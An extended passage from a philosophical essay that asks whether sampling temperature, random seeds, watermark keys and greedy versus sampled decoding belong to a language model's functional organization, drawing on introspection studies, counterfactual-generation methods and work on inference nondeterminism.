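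The temperature a user requests may not determine the token probabilities. Dai and Fan asked models to count identical items and estimated the longest list each model could usually count correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, five scans gave limits from 370 to 424 items. This was the widest spread, relative to the estimate, among the ten models they rescanned, and the other nine had no temperature control. A functionalist who wants the machine table of a commercial model has to find out what the service does as well as what temperature the user requested.

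### Temperature as a trait in people

Psychologists use the softmax formula in reverse, estimating a temperature from a person's choices. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two options that pay out at different, unknown rates. A common model assumes that the person estimates each option's value, updates the estimate after every reward, and chooses between the options with softmax probabilities. Researchers then find the learning rate and temperature that best fit each person's choices. They treat both numbers as characteristics of the person and may compare them across ages or diagnoses.

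Suppose someone values one option 2 points above another. According to the formula, they choose the higher-valued option 88 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 62 percent of the time at temperature 4. A person with the higher temperature acts less consistently on their estimate of which option is better, but that estimate is not necessarily wrong.

The algebra of the output weights applies here too. A difference of 4 points at temperature 2 also gives 88 percent, so choices alone can't distinguish someone who cares a lot and chooses noisily from someone who cares less and chooses more consistently. Researchers avoid the problem by fixing the scale of the values, for example by counting each reward as one point, and then estimating the temperature. Another convention would treat some of the same difference between people as a difference in how much they value the reward.

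Psychologists include temperature when they describe how a person decides, which supports counting its effect as part of how a system is organized. It doesn't show that the brain has a separate part that works like a sampler. A fitted temperature also reflects whatever the psychologists' model leaves out, such as lapses of attention or a strategy the researchers didn't consider. In a language model, the temperature is a known number in a specific line of code. But a machine table records only the resulting probabilities, so the two cases are alike at that level.

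### Can a model tell what its temperature is?

If temperature were part of a model's mind, one might expect the model to have some access to it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model can have such access in a minimal sense. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Their definition doesn't require consciousness or direct observation of the state.

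They tried several prompts on Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model. When they asked for its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it confused the setting with body temperature. With a better prompt, they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered that the temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that it was high.

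Comșa and Shanahan count these temperature reports as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They contrast them with a newer model's account of writing a poem. That model, Gemini Pro 1.5, falsely claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, and they think its account imitated what human writers say about their work. They presented the temperature reports as examples and didn't measure how often such reports are right.

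In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but this isn't introspection. Song and colleagues require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Guessing the sampling temperature from a sentence about elephants doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone who reads the sentence can do the same.

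They ran two experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real temperature was, every model nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

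In the second experiment, Song and colleagues gave all four models sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each model guessed the setting used for its own sentences and for the other models' sentences. The guesses were no better than chance, and the models' original reports about themselves were no more accurate than guesses by other models. The comparison was slightly unfair to the self-reports, because a model writing at temperature 2 also samples its report at temperature 2, while the guesses used temperature zero. But the models also failed when they judged their own sentences at temperature zero, so noise in the reports can't fully explain the result.

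Temperature may leave little trace in a chatbot's short reply. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003 have about the median entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in a chat model's own responses. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the second token's probability to only about 0.02. Comșa and Shanahan chose Gemini Pro 1.0 partly because its text varied more with temperature than that of Gemini Pro 1.5. A longer text would contain more evidence of the temperature, but an outsider reading it would have the same evidence.

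### Is self-access a test of what is inside?

With an ordinary sampler, temperature can affect the network's later computation only through the sampled tokens added to the context. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes a criterion of "internality", under which a self-report doesn't count as introspective if the internal state influences it through the model's sampled output. By that standard, no model with an ordinary sampler could introspect on its temperature.

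Models can sometimes detect random changes earlier in their computation. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 billion to 36 billion weights. While a model processed a sentence, they either added random noise to its activations or applied dropout, which sets a random share of them to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. They then asked the model a question with two possible answers and took the answer with the higher score. The model wrote nothing in between, so the information could not have come through sampled text.

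When the experimenters altered one of two sentences, all eight models could identify it at least about 80 percent of the time at suitable strengths, and most reached 100 percent. At moderate strengths, the models still answered ordinary questions about the two sentences almost perfectly, so they weren't just drawn to the altered one. Given a single unaltered sentence, no model reported a change more than 12.6 percent of the time. When that sentence was altered at the highest strengths in the test range, most models reported a change at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and at least 96 percent for noise.

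Telling the two kinds of change apart was harder. Two Qwen models identified the kind more accurately as the changes became stronger, although their technical documents describe no training on either kind. Several other models learned the difference from examples in the prompt.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason to be cautious about such results. They altered one of nine sentences in versions of OLMo 3 from different points in its training, and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the network's activity. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of the base model's training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2 percent, well above the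 one in nine expected by chance. An altered sentence leaves an obvious trace, so a model can report its location without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

Noise and temperature differ mainly in where they act. Noise in the activations affects everything the network computes afterwards, including its answer, while temperature acts only after the network's last computation in the step. Whether a model can report something therefore depends on whether information about it reaches the process that produces the report, and being reportable is a poor guide to whether something belongs to the system.

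A model's failure to detect its temperature does not show that temperature is outside the system. In any given context, the original network at temperature 2 and the edited network, with output weights half as large and temperature 1, have the same activity up to the final multiplication. With the same random numbers, they write the same text, including the same answer to a question about temperature. If failure to detect the factor of 2 put it outside the first system, it would also put it outside the second, where it is part of the weights. Nor does detecting something show that it belongs to the system, since the models in the noise experiments detected something that experimenters had added from outside.

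AutoDeco could give a model better access to its temperature without changing the text. Its heads compute the temperature from the network's activity, and much of the information they use remains available to later steps through the key-value cache. A model might learn to report the temperature from that information. If a programmer copied the same sequence of temperatures into an ordinary sampler, the probabilities for that text and the information in the cache would be the same, so the model's ability to report the temperature would not depend on which code had applied it.

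People are in a similar position. They can't directly sense the softmax temperature that a psychologist fits to their choices, and would have to estimate it by looking back over what they chose. They also can't observe the processing that turns signals from their eyes into a view of a room. Functionalists don't conclude that the temperature or the visual processing is outside the person's functional organization.

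## Is the random seed part of the machine, an input, or neither?

Temperature affects how likely each token is, but the token the sampler picks also depends on a random number. Alan Turing (1950) described a "digital computer with a random element" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 17 years before Putnam's paper. Such a computer can follow instructions like throwing a die and storing the result. Turing added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine whose choices depend on the digits of pi would behave similarly.

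The two-token model can run on pi too. The decimals of pi, taken in pairs, give the numbers 0.14, 0.15, 0.92, 0.65, 0.35, 0.89, 0.79 and 0.32. Starting from *a* at temperature 1, they produce the text *a a b a a b b a*. Nobody could tell from this text whether the numbers behind it came from pi or dice.

In a chatbot, a pseudo-random generator takes the place of pi, and its seed can come from many places. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) mentions the time the program runs, a number written into the source code and a number from another program. Some services also let users send a seed with the prompt. A seed in the source code looks like part of the machine, like any other constant. A user's seed is an input, although its effects persist in the generator's state, much as the prompt's effects persist in the context. A seed from the clock could be either,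 depending on whether the clock counts as part of the system.

Phillips's *Computability and Probabilistic machines* explains a 1956 paper in which de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro treated chance as an input. They defined a probabilistic machine as a deterministic machine that reads a tape of random ones and zeros, and asked whether the random tape lets a machine list any set of symbols that no deterministic machine can list. It doesn't if a procedure exists for calculating every digit of the probability of a one, as it does for one half. Phillips finds this hard to accept, because an endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be a sequence that no machine could compute. But under one of the 1956 paper's definitions, a set counts only if the machine has some chance of listing exactly that set, and the chance of getting any particular endless series of tosses is zero.

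In 1971, the mathematician John Conway similarly wrote that the theory of deterministic machines can cover probabilistic ones if we add inputs "accessible only to gremlins".

A functionalist's third option is to leave out the random numbers and describe only the token probabilities. The options differ in how much of the sampler's workings they include in the functional organization.

### One machine table, several ways to use the noise

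Researchers call the random numbers that a sampler uses at a step its noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each step as

$$t_i = f(d_i, u_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the list of probabilities for the next token, $u_i$ is a noise value that doesn't depend on the context, and $f$ is a fixed rule that returns a token. Any probabilistic step can take this form. For example, if $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $f$ can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and return the token whose piece contains $u_i$.

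Other rules give the same probabilities, however, and they can disagree about what would have happened in a different context. Suppose the last token in the two-token model was *a* and the model emitted *a*. If the last token had been *b* and the noise had been the same, would the model still have emitted *a*? Here are three ways to build the sampler:

- **Same rule.** The noise is one number. The model emits *a* if the number is below 0.6 after *a*, or below 0.7 after *b*.
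- **Fresh noise.** The noise is two independent numbers. The sampler uses the first after *a* and the second after *b*, with the same cuts.
- **Reversed rule.** The noise is one number, and the cut after *a* is still 0.6. After *b*, the model emits *a* if the number is above 0.3, so *a* has the upper part of the line.

The table gives the probability of each type of noise, classified by what it would produce in the two contexts.

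| | Same rule | Fresh noise | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* in both contexts | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| *a* after *a*, but *b* after *b* | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| *b* after *a*, but *a* after *b* | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| *b* in both contexts | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total probability of *a* after *a* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total probability of *a* after *b* | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answer to the question | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

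The answer is the first row divided by 0.60, because the model did emit *a* after *a*. The three samplers have the same machine table on the probabilistic description, but their answers are 1, 0.70 and 0.50. Mixtures of these rules can give any answer between 0.50 and 1. The range is wider for less likely tokens. If a token has probability 0.1 in one context and 0.2 in another, the answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

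The probabilistic table covers what the system would have done in other states, as a Description must. It implies that the model would have emitted *a* after *b* with probability 0.70. It doesn't specify what the model would have done with the same noise, which depends on how the programmer built the sampler.

That further fact becomes part of the functional organization if the noise is an input. In state B, the input 0.8 leads to *b* under the same rule and to *a* under the reversed rule, so the two samplers have different machine tables. The fresh-noise sampler has different inputs, since it needs two numbers at each step. The seeded description also distinguishes the samplers, because reversing the rule after *b* changes the entries for 0.72 and 0.91 in the eight-state table.

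### Replaying the noise

There are practical reasons to ask what a model would have written with the same noise. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, and asked how it would have gone if the model had called her Maeve. Changing the name and running the model again also changes the noise, so a different ending might come from the noise rather than the name.

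Chatzi and colleagues build the sampler with the Gumbel-max method, which adds separate noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The sampler computes the noise for each token as $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. To find what would have happened in another context, the program computes the new logits, adds the same noise the sampler used at that step, and again picks the token with the highest total.

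In the two-token model, suppose the noise is 0.3 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. After *a*, the logits are 0.405 and 0, so the totals are 0.705 and 0.5 and the sampler picks *a*. After *b*, the logits are 0.847 and 0, so the totals are 1.147 and 0.5 and it also picks *a*. If the noise for *b* were 0.9 instead, the sampler would pick *b* after *a* and *a* after *b*. Whenever the sampler picks *a* after *a*, it also picks *a* after *b* with the same noise, because *a* has a larger lead in the logits there. The Gumbel-max answer to the earlier question is therefore 1.

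With two tokens, this method matches the same-rule sampler, but with a third token, *c*, the two methods can disagree. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, in that order along the line. The number 0.55 selects *b*, whose piece runs from 0.4 to 0.6. In another context, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The piece for *b* then runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so 0.55 selects *c*, even though *b*'s probability has risen by half and *c*'s by only a quarter.

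Gumbel-max rules out such switches. If it picked *b* in the first context, then with the same noise it can pick *c* in the second only if *c*'s probability has grown by a larger factor than *b*'s. This property, called counterfactual stability, is the main reason Chatzi and colleagues chose the method.

Chatzi and colleagues record the generator's state at every step so that they can replay the noise when the program restarts partway through an edited story. Reusing the seed would not be enough, because the generator would start over and supply the noise for the first step instead of the current one.

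With the noise replayed, the story about Maeve began like the story about Lyra, with the captain seeking an island that grants a single wish. But Lyra reached for treasure and the island faded away, while Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The difference must come from the network, because the noise stayed the same and the new name changed the network's probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues also edited answers to 2,000 questions. For both models they tested, replaying the noise produced text closer to the original than using new noise did.

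*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for texts whose sampling noise nobody recorded. The algorithm randomly draws noise values that would have made Gumbel-max pick the observed tokens. At each position, it first draws a total (logit plus noise) for the observed token, then draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the logits to get the noise.

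They used this to look for side effects of editing a model's weights. One edit was supposed to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome. Of the replayed sentences, 54.6 percent put the museum in Rome and the rest still put it in Paris. Other details also changed. The original model wrote that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, and the edited one wrote that Pope Hadrian established it in 1108.

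Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel-max is not the only way to describe a model's noise, but they defend it by citing precedent. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled human choice as a process in which each option gets a value plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for every token, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. That explains the choice of Gumbel noise, but it doesn't establish that any particular sampler works like Thurstone's model.

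They also count the sampler's deterministic parts, such as a top-k cut-off, as part of the network's computation and treat only the noise as coming from outside.

Replaying the same noise favors the same token even when the token's meaning has changed. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine an adventure game in which a program chooses option 2, which is to hide from a bear in one scene but to face a lion in another. The noise that made "2" win in the first scene also makes it more likely in the second, so a cautious choice becomes evidence for a reckless one. They propose carrying over a description of the action, such as whether it was brave, instead of the token. A functionalist interested in beliefs and desires has a similar reason to doubt that "the same noise" corresponds to anything psychological.

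### Is it still the same model?

Beckers argues that replaying Gumbel noise mixes two ways of interpreting a language model. The literal interpretation resembles the seeded description, because the seed and the details of the generator determine each token. Under this interpretation, if we know the noise, every question about what would have happened has a definite yes or no answer. For example, for the same-rule sampler with the number 0.35, the model would certainly have emitted *a* after *b*.

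On the idealized interpretation, the token is a random event with a certain probability, and there is no noise behind it to hold fixed. The model emitted *a* after *a*, but this gives no information about what it would have emitted after *b*, so the answer is just the 0.70 in the machine table. To learn what a chatbot might have replied to a different prompt, one can give it that prompt. This doesn't require access to the sampler, so it works for commercial models too.

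Beckers prefers the idealized interpretation and gives an example of a program that uses the time of day as its seed. Suppose someone runs it on Tuesday and asks what it would most likely have written in response to another prompt. On the literal interpretation, the answer may be completely different if the question adds that it was Wednesday. Changes in processor time or the generator's state would have the same effect. When computer scientists define what a probabilistic program means, they usually avoid this sensitivity by treating a random draw as a basic operation and ignoring how the computer carries it out.

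The literal answers aren't false, and they are sometimes useful. An engineer who wants to reproduce a fault has to restore the generator's state, and a gambler who can read that state can beat a computerized card game. But Beckers's example shows that these answers depend on details that rarely matter to someone who asks what a language model would say. This is also a reason not to include the seed in a chatbot's psychological organization, because starting the program a second later could then give the chatbot a different state of mind before it received any text.

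Beckers thinks the Gumbel-max researchers combine parts of both interpretations. They treat the noise as a real cause of the token, as in the literal interpretation. But they assume that replacing a model's sampling method with Gumbel-max leaves the model the same, which makes sense only if the sampling method doesn't matter.

This objection is stronger against Ravfogel and colleagues' project than against Chatzi and colleagues'. Chatzi and colleagues' program uses Gumbel noise and records the generator's state, so their results are true of the program they built, though not of every program that runs the same network. Ravfogel and colleagues produced their original Wikipedia-style sentences with ordinary sampling, then inferred noise as if Gumbel-max had picked the tokens. That noise need not correspond to anything that happened in the computer.

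More recently, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, apply the method to student essays. They infer the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's essay, then replay that noise while asking the model for a version that deserves a better grade, so that the new essay resembles the original. The method matched the intended scores better than three alternatives on both sets of student writing. But no sampler wrote the student's essay, so the noise here is only a mathematical tool for keeping the two texts similar.

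On the probabilistic description, replacing one sampler with another that has the same probabilities changes nothing, so Chatzi and colleagues can call the result the same system. But they can't, on that description, treat "what it would have written with the same noise" as a fact about the system. Beckers's view fits this description well. Beckers counts different temperature settings as effectively different models because their probabilities differ, but regards the method of drawing the token as irrelevant.

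Beckers also objects that the Gumbel-max answers have features that nobody has justified. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with each number equally likely, and the probabilities would be the same for a second prompt. Counterfactual stability implies that the model would certainly have picked the same number given the second prompt, whereas Beckers holds that all thousand numbers would have been equally likely.

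Gumbel-max can shift the probabilities even where stability has no effect. In another of Beckers's examples, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model picks the second. In a different context, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability excludes neither the first token nor the third, so Beckers leaves them at 0.4 and 0.6, but Gumbel-max changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. Since neither token was picked in the original context, their noise can't have been very high, so noise is less likely to overcome the third token's higher probability. Beckers suggests that anyone who wants stability can require it directly by excluding certain outcomes, without assuming any noise.

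Even if we leave out the noise, the answers to some of these questions can depend on how we define the model's states. Beckers assumes that if a step would have taken place in the same circumstances, it would have had the same outcome. This assumption never applies to a real language model given a different prompt, because the prompt stays in the context and changes the circumstances of every later step. Beckers points out that the result doesn't carry over to processes in which each step depends only on the current state.

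The two-token model is such a process if its states are A and B. Suppose it started from *a* and wrote *a b*, and we want the probability that its second new token would still have been *b* if it had started from *b*. With whole contexts as states, the probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.37. With A and B as states, the model would have been in state A at the second step in 70 percent of cases. In those cases it would again have emitted *b*, because it was also in state A at that step in the actual run. The probability is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. The two descriptions give every text the same probability but give different probabilities for what would have happened.

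### Can a deterministic generator produce real chances?

The idealized interpretation treats 0.60 as a basic fact about the model, although the computer follows fixed rules throughout. Philosophers disagree about whether objective chance, as opposed to someone's uncertainty, can exist in a deterministic world. Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that it can't, except for chances of 0 and 1, partly because an event can have a chance above zero only if it can still happen. If the last token is *a* and the generator's next number is 0.35, then *b* can't come next, so its chance is zero. Someone who says the chance is 0.40 would only be expressing ignorance of the generator's state. McCoy (2019), in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, also rejects attempts to combine determinism with chance.

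On the other side, Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, points out that sciences other than fundamental physics can have probabilistic laws even in a deterministic world. Glynn thinks the probabilities in these laws do what chances are supposed to do, so they should count as chances.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, develop this idea with a formal model that represents a system by its possible states and histories, which are sequences of states over time. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, what has happened so far allows only one continuation. Whether a history is deterministic can depend on how finely one describes the states. A coin toss may be deterministic when described molecule by molecule but have two possible continuations when described only as a coin in the air.

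The two-token model has the same two levels. In the eight-state table, each state has exactly one successor. If we describe only the tokens, an initial *a* can lead to *a* or *b*, depending on where the generator starts. List and Pivato argue that probabilities at the higher level don't have to reflect mere ignorance, because each level has its own set of events. The events at the token level include the next token but not the generator's next number. Schaffer's argument about 0.35 relies on a fact from the lower level.

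In *Blocking an Argument for Emergent Chance*, Kinney (2021) replies that an influential argument of this kind depends on a particular way of relating coarse events to fine ones, and proposes a different one.

Pseudo-random generators also raise a difficulty that coins don't, because a long enough text can reveal the generator's state, and List and Pivato's definition includes the whole history in what has happened so far. With the tiny four-number generator, if the first new token after *a* is *a*, the generator must have returned 0.35, and the rest of the text is settled. For a generator with a 64-bit state, about 70 tokens are typically enough to single out one state, since the two-token model's text carries about 0.94 bits of information per token at temperature 1. After that, only one continuation is possible, even at the level of tokens. This is true even if no reader can work out the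 continuation, because the definition depends on what is possible, not on what anyone can calculate.

On their account, therefore, if tokens are the right level of description, a long text generated from a single seed has real chances only near its beginning. A coin is different because every toss brings in new details from the hand and the air. A language model could have the same advantage if its computer kept collecting noise from a physical source. A coarser level of description might also help, because if we describe only the topic of each sentence, for instance, we can infer much less about the generator from the history.

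Putnam's theory may not need chances, since the entry 0.60 can stand for the share of generator states that lead to *a*. Schaffer could accept that share as an objective fact about the program. If a machine table did require chances, the same problem would arise for people. In a deterministic world, human brains wouldn't have any chances between 0 and 1 either, so people would have to be deterministic automata. Few functionalists would want a theory of pain to depend on whether the world is deterministic.

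### A secret key in place of a seed

Watermarking software, which lets a company recognize text that its model wrote, can sharpen this problem by using a secret key instead of an ordinary seed. In one design, a function takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The sampler converts these numbers into Gumbel noise, adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total, as usual.

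A token with a high number is more likely to be chosen, so anyone who has the key can test a text by computing the numbers of its tokens. Suppose the two-token model uses a function of the last 20 tokens. The numbers would average about 0.5 in text from another source and about 0.65 in text from this model. Over 100 tokens, an average of 0.65 would be more than five standard errors above 0.5. Someone without the key would see only text in which *a* follows *a* about 60 percent of the time.

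To that person, the model would look like one with an ordinary sampler. But if someone could return each model to exactly the same context, the ordinary sampler might pick *a* the first time and *b* the second, while the keyed sampler would pick the same token every time. The exception would be if small numerical differences, which neither a seed nor a key controls, changed the result. The context and the key together determine the noise, so there is no separate generator state to track.

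With ordinary sampling, the machine table is deterministic only if we add the generator's state to the context. If the key is built in, the context alone determines the next token, so every entry in the table is 0 or 1. An entry of 0.60 for *a* would then be correct only as the share of possible keys that would make the model emit *a* in that context, not as the frequency with which the model emits it there.

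List and Pivato's levels don't restore chance here if the key counts as a fixed part of the machine. In ordinary software, the same opening can have several continuations because each conversation can start with a new seed. The key stays the same across conversations, so even the first token after a given opening has only one possible value. An observer's inability to predict a text is therefore weaker evidence of chance than it may seem.

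On average, the keyed sampler does match what Beckers says would have happened in a different context. Changing the last token from *a* to *b* gives the function a new input, which produces unrelated noise, so the system behaves like the fresh-noise sampler without receiving any fresh noise. If the model emitted *a* after *a*, then about 70 percent of the keys consistent with that would also have made it emit *a* after *b*, though the actual key either would or would not have done so.

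A full description of the program has to include the key, which is a constant inside the program, as the weights are. But replacing the key would change nearly every long text the model produces without making the model more likely to discuss any topic or give any answer. Similarly, Turing's imagined machine could use the digits of the square root of 2 instead of pi. A functionalist describing the model's psychology has good reason to ignore such a change, in which case the relevant probabilities are averages over possible keys.

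That choice sets aside the fact that the keyed sampler, like greedy decoding, always produces the same token from the same context. Across many contexts, though, the two produce very different texts. The two-token model with a key follows *a* with *a* about 60 percent of the time, while the greedy version always does.

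## Are greedy and sampled decoding two different functional systems?

With greedy decoding, the two-token model emits *a* forever. With sampled decoding at temperature 1, it emits *b* about 36 percent of the time. A difference this large suggests that one network makes two functional systems when people run it in these two ways. The argument goes as follows:

1. Systems with different machine tables differ in functional organization.
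2. Greedy and sampled decoding give the same network different machine tables.
3. So the network with greedy decoding and the network with sampled decoding differ in functional organization.

Greedy and sampled decoding have different tables in the probabilistic and seeded descriptions, but the same table in the network description. In the probabilistic description, greedy decoding changes both rows, because the system now emits *a* with probability 1 whether the last token was *a* or *b*. States A and B then lead to the same behavior, so the greedy system needs only one state, while the sampled system needs two. In the seeded description, greedy decoding changes five of the eight entries from *b* to *a*.

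The claim that different tables make different organizations also needs qualifying, because a system has a functional organization only relative to a Description. The two systems can pass Block's looser test of equivalence, because the network table describes both, but they fail the stricter one, because their probabilistic tables differ. The argument therefore works only on the view that an adequate table must include the choice of tokens as well as the network.

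Even where the argument works, it doesn't show that the greedy and sampled systems differ mentally. Putnam's hypothesis allows creatures with different machine tables to share a mental state, so the two systems could have different organizations of the same mental kind. A functionalist needs to know how much the two organizations differ and in what respects.

In the two-token model, greedy and sampled decoding differ too much to match even approximately. Greedy decoding raises the probability of *a* from 0.60 to 1 after *a* and from 0.70 to 1 after *b*, and both changes are far larger than the earlier margin of 0.15. An observer needed about 290 tokens to tell a temperature of 1 from 2, but a single *b* rules out greedy decoding, and one usually appears within the first two or three tokens of a sampled run. If the text contains only *a*, six tokens are enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favor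 of greedy decoding.

Under the rule that matches tables by a single power, greedy decoding is a different machine from sampling at any positive temperature, because no positive power turns 0.60 into exactly 1. Oddly, the rule separates greedy decoding from sampling at a temperature of 0.01, although nobody could tell the two apart, but groups temperatures of 0.01 and 100 together.

### Is greedy decoding deterministic in practice?

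On a real server, the same prompt at temperature zero can produce different texts because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. When the two highest logits are nearly equal, a rounding error like this can reverse their order.

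The same prompt can get a different reply when a server's traffic changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of addition. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same results, but users can't control what other people send. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. However, multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

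Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used new routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

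The number format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, but between 49 and 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the task, gave different texts in the two formats. The texts diverged where the top two logits were nearly tied. For one small model, the median gap at that point was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties in BF16. Where the texts agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

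The two-token model's logit gaps of 0.405 and 0.847 are more than ten times the typical rounding error in a logit, which Du and colleagues put at about 0.026, so rounding would almost never make the model's greedy version emit *b*.

Different text can still lead to the same outcome. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical tokens in the two formats only 26.2 percent of the time, but its two programs both passed or both failed the tests 97.6 percent of the time. Outcomes changed more often on school mathematics problems, where changing the format turned 19 percent of the model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

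Long reasoning gives small errors more opportunities to spread. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models greedily on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights, running in BF16, accuracy on the 2024 AIME (a high-school mathematics contest) had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The standard deviation of its response length on a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems, but the variation in length is very large.

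The probabilistic table for greedy decoding on an ordinary server therefore contains some entries between 0 and 1. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose measuring this variation by a system's background temperature, which is the temperature at which an ideal system would vary as much as the real one does at a setting of zero. The comparison makes sense because a very low temperature also affects only near-ties. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens whose logits differ by 0.00001 are almost equally likely, while a gap of 0.405 leaves the lower token practically no chance. A greedy system with a background temperature this low would still differ greatly from one that samples at temperature 1.

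A functionalist can record this variation by treating batch size as an input, by leaving it out of the table and including only the resulting probabilities, or by counting it as a source of malfunctions, like the flood in Block's example. On Block and Fodor's strict standard, even a greedy program in BF16 and the same program in FP16 have no states in common, so counting them as one system already requires a looser standard.

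The difference between greedy and sampled decoding also doesn't depend on repeatability. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that uses the new routines and lets users attach a seed to each request, so sampled text is repeatable too when the seed is the same. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Both systems are deterministic in the seeded description, but their probabilistic tables still differ.

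Users who ask for greedy decoding don't always get it, because some services ignore the temperature setting. This happened with OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of language models on a graduate economics exam.

### Does a mind need unpredictable arithmetic?

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, argue that this leftover variation might help a language model to have something like a mind. In their account, rounding and an arbitrary order of execution create tiny differences, and the network's chaotic dynamics enlarge them until nobody can repeat a run exactly. They call such runs "mortal", by analogy with living things. They also suggest that meaning may require indeterminism, because if starting conditions and fixed laws determine everything a system does, its meanings can't affect what it does.

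Karelin and colleagues are right that tiny differences can grow into different texts, as the Feynman experiment illustrates. But they call the indeterminism intrinsic, and that experiment suggests it isn't. The differences came from other people's requests, and a fixed order of addition removed them from a very large model. Karelin and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that complete determinism may be impractical for the most advanced models because it slows them down. A slowdown of a third is a real drawback, but it doesn't make the variation intrinsic.

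Karelin and colleagues also propose a test that works against their own case. They write that the randomness has no constructive role if someone can remove it without affecting the system's behavior. Removing the rounding differences left a model that wrote one biography of Feynman instead of 80, and they present no evidence that such a model is less capable. Their main evidence is that the variation became noticeable as models improved, but those models also changed in many other ways.

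Deliberate sampling is a better candidate for useful randomness, since turning it off can make a model fail at tasks it could otherwise do.

### Why does greedy decoding get stuck?

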